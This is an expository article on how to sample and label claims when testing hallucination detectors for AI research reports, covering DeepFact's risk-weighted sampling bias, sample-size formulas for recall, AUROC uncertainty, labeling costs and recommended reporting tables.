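*DeepFact* samples claims from deep research reports, long answers that AI agents write after searching the literature. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and one difficult claim can take an expert hours to check. The researchers therefore sampled 40 claims per report, using a scale of importance with a quota for each level. These are the scale and the paper's example quotas:

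| Level | Meaning | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5, backbone claim | the main conclusion fails without it | 40% |
| 4, critical support | key evidence for a backbone claim | 35% |
| 3, standard support | helpful background or secondary evidence | 20% |
| 2, minor context | a definition or side remark | 5% |
| 1, irrelevant | off-topic, redundant or a splitting error | 0% |

Within each level, the sampling favors risky claims. SmolAgents, a search agent running on GPT-4.1, first checks every claim. Claims it accepts get a weight of 1, and claims it rejects or is unsure about get a larger weight, ρ. The probability of drawing a claim is proportional to its weight.

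Letting an automatic checker decide what looks risky biases the test unless the tester corrects for it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and the checker flags 60 of the false claims and 90 of the true ones. If flagged claims are four times as likely to enter the sample, the checker's measured rates change:

| | All claims | Sample, without reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's recall | 60% | 86% |
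| Checker's false-positive rate | 10% | 31% |

The sample over-represents the errors that the checker catches, which makes the checker's recall look much better than it is and its false-positive rate look worse. The same would happen to a detector that makes similar mistakes, but not to one whose mistakes are unrelated to the checker's.

In *DeepFact*, SmolAgents was also one of the verifiers being scored, and experts saw its verdicts when they first revised their labels. Its 68.8% accuracy could be too high or too low, because the two distortions have opposite effects. Reweighting would remove the sampling bias, but the paper doesn't give the value of ρ. A tester can avoid the problem by using a checker that won't be scored and publishing each claim's probability of selection.

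The sampling also affects the error rate. In the test, 27.0% of claims were unsupported, not counting errors that the researchers inserted. The rate for whole reports is probably lower, since the sample favored claims that SmolAgents doubted.

With the inserted errors, about 40% of the 621 test claims are unsupported, so accepting every claim would be about 60% accurate. Four established checkers, Factcheck-GPT, SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE, were less accurate, at 52.5% to 58.5%. *DeepFact* treats supported claims as the positive class, so its reported recall is the share of supported claims that a checker accepts. The research agent GPT-Researcher has a recall of 98.9%, but its scores imply that it caught only about 22% of the unsupported claims.

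### How many hallucinated claims does a test need?

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give a formula from medical testing. To estimate a recall of about R to within L either way with 95% confidence, at prevalence π, a random sample needs

> number of items = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / (L² × π)

Without π, the formula gives the number of hallucinated items. If the tester expects a recall of 80%, the numbers are:

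| | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 62 | 246 |
| Claims to label at 25% prevalence | 246 | 984 |
| Claims to label at 5% prevalence | 1,230 | 4,918 |
| Claims to label at 2% prevalence | 3,074 | 12,294 |

A tester who cannot predict the recall should plan for 50%, which requires 97 hallucinated claims. Finding that many takes about 4,800 labels at 2% prevalence. Each group with its own recall figure needs the same number of hallucinated claims. Such planning used to be rare even in medicine. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey in which only one of 40 diagnostic-test studies in leading eye journals reported a sample-size calculation.

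Even the careful labeling by Lin and colleagues found only 20 hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them, so the 95% interval for its recall runs from 64% to 95%.

### Five false claims in a biography audit

AUROC is also uncertain when there are few errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia, without seeing the confidences. It labeled 20 claims as contradicted, but a manual check changed 15 of those labels. The final labels were 83 supported, 5 contradicted and 12 with insufficient evidence.

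Leaving out those 12, the AUROC was 0.884. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, provide a way to estimate its standard error. For an AUROC of A, with m hallucinated and n sound items,

> standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random hallucinated items both have higher risk scores than a random sound one, approximately A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the probability that one random hallucinated item has a higher score than both of two random sound ones, approximately 2A²/(1 + A). Here Q₁ is 0.792 and Q₂ is 0.830, so with m = 5 and n = 83 the standard error is 0.099.

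Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, although AUROC can't exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil recommend asymmetric intervals in such cases. An interval calculated from the log-odds of the AUROC runs from about 0.53 to 0.98, so the detector could be barely better than guessing or nearly perfect. Meyer and colleagues call the result descriptive.

Adding more supported claims would hardly reduce the standard error. It would still be 0.098 with 10,000 extra supported claims and the same five contradicted ones, but 0.030 with 62 contradicted claims and the original 83 supported ones. *Resolving power* (2023) shows the same limitation in a simulation with 10,000 items, 1% of them positive, where an AUROC of 0.65 still had a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.70.

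*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a cautious rule of thumb for planning, which is that the standard error is at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the smaller class. If hallucinated claims are the smaller class, 40 of them give a bound of about 0.08 and 150 give about 0.04.

Comparing two detectors takes more items. Hanley and McNeil calculate that, with separate samples, each sample needs 176 items of each class to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90. Running both detectors on the same claims usually requires fewer items, if the analysis compares the detectors claim by claim.

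All these formulas assume independent items, but errors cluster within texts. *DeepFact* therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole reports. Its verifier was 14.7 points more accurate than GPT-Researcher, with a 95% interval of 7.4 to 23.3.

### Costs and objections

Labeling difficult claims takes a lot of expert time. Labeling 944 claims for *DeepFact* took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim, including three rounds in which experts reviewed agents' verdicts. At that pace, labeling 3,074 claims would take about 1,300 hours, though biographies would probably be quicker.

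Expertise doesn't guarantee good labels either. Working alone, *DeepFact*'s experts were right on 60.8% of the hidden test claims with known answers. Because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, most of their mistakes were inserted errors they overlooked. After the three rounds of review, they were right on 90.9%.

Importance is also subjective. *DeepFact*'s scale measures importance to a report's thesis, so a drug dose in a background paragraph might be rated level 2 even though it is the claim most likely to hurt someone. Disagreement about which group a claim belongs in doesn't bias the reweighted totals as long as the tester knows how likely each claim was to be selected, but it does change each group's results. Two people can sort the same claims independently, report how often they agree, and check whether moving the disputed claims between groups changes the conclusions.

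An enriched sample also distorts calibration. In the two-group example, 20% of the labeled claims are false, compared with 2.5% of the collection, so probabilities fitted to the sample without weights will generally be too high for ordinary text. Fine-tuned detectors can likewise learn the wrong error rate from their training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) examined a detector trained on summaries that mostly had little hallucinated text. The detector predicted similarly low amounts on other test sets, even where hallucinations were more common. Applying the sampling weights when fitting probabilities corrects for the sample's mix, but a few heavily weighted easy claims can then make the fit unstable.

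The last objection is that small groups give noisy results. *DeepFact*'s test set has about 135 errors that the researchers didn't insert. If those errors followed the example quotas, only about seven would be at level 2. A tester with a limited budget may do better with two or three broad groups than with five levels of importance, each split by risk.

### What to report

The two-group example also shows why trivial baselines are necessary. On the natural mix, a rule that flags every substantive claim has 25% precision and 100% recall, while the detector has 32% precision and 80% recall. On substantive claims alone, the detector's precision rises to 57%, more than twice the baseline's, because most of its false alarms are on easy claims, which a reader can dismiss quickly. Answer length and simple text comparisons are also useful baselines, since *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) cites evidence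 that both can make weak benchmarks look solved.

This table gives a full report for the example. The precision figures for other prevalences assume the same mix of true claims, and the last row assumes the detector flags 40 of the uncheckable claims.

| What to report | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% in the sample, 2.5% in the natural mix |
| Group sizes | substantive: 400 of 1,000 labeled, 100 false; easy: 100 of 9,000 labeled, none false |
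| Recall by group | substantive: 80% (95% interval 71% to 87%); easy: unknown |
| False-positive rate by group | substantive: 20% (16% to 25%); easy: 3% (1% to 8%) |
| Precision at several prevalences | 16% at 1%, 32% at 2.5%, 49% at 5%, 67% at 10% |
| Trivial baselines on the natural mix | flag everything: 2.5% precision; flag every substantive claim: 25% precision; both have 100% recall |
| Uncheckable claims | 500 set aside, 40 of them flagged; precision falls from 32% to 30% if they count as sound |
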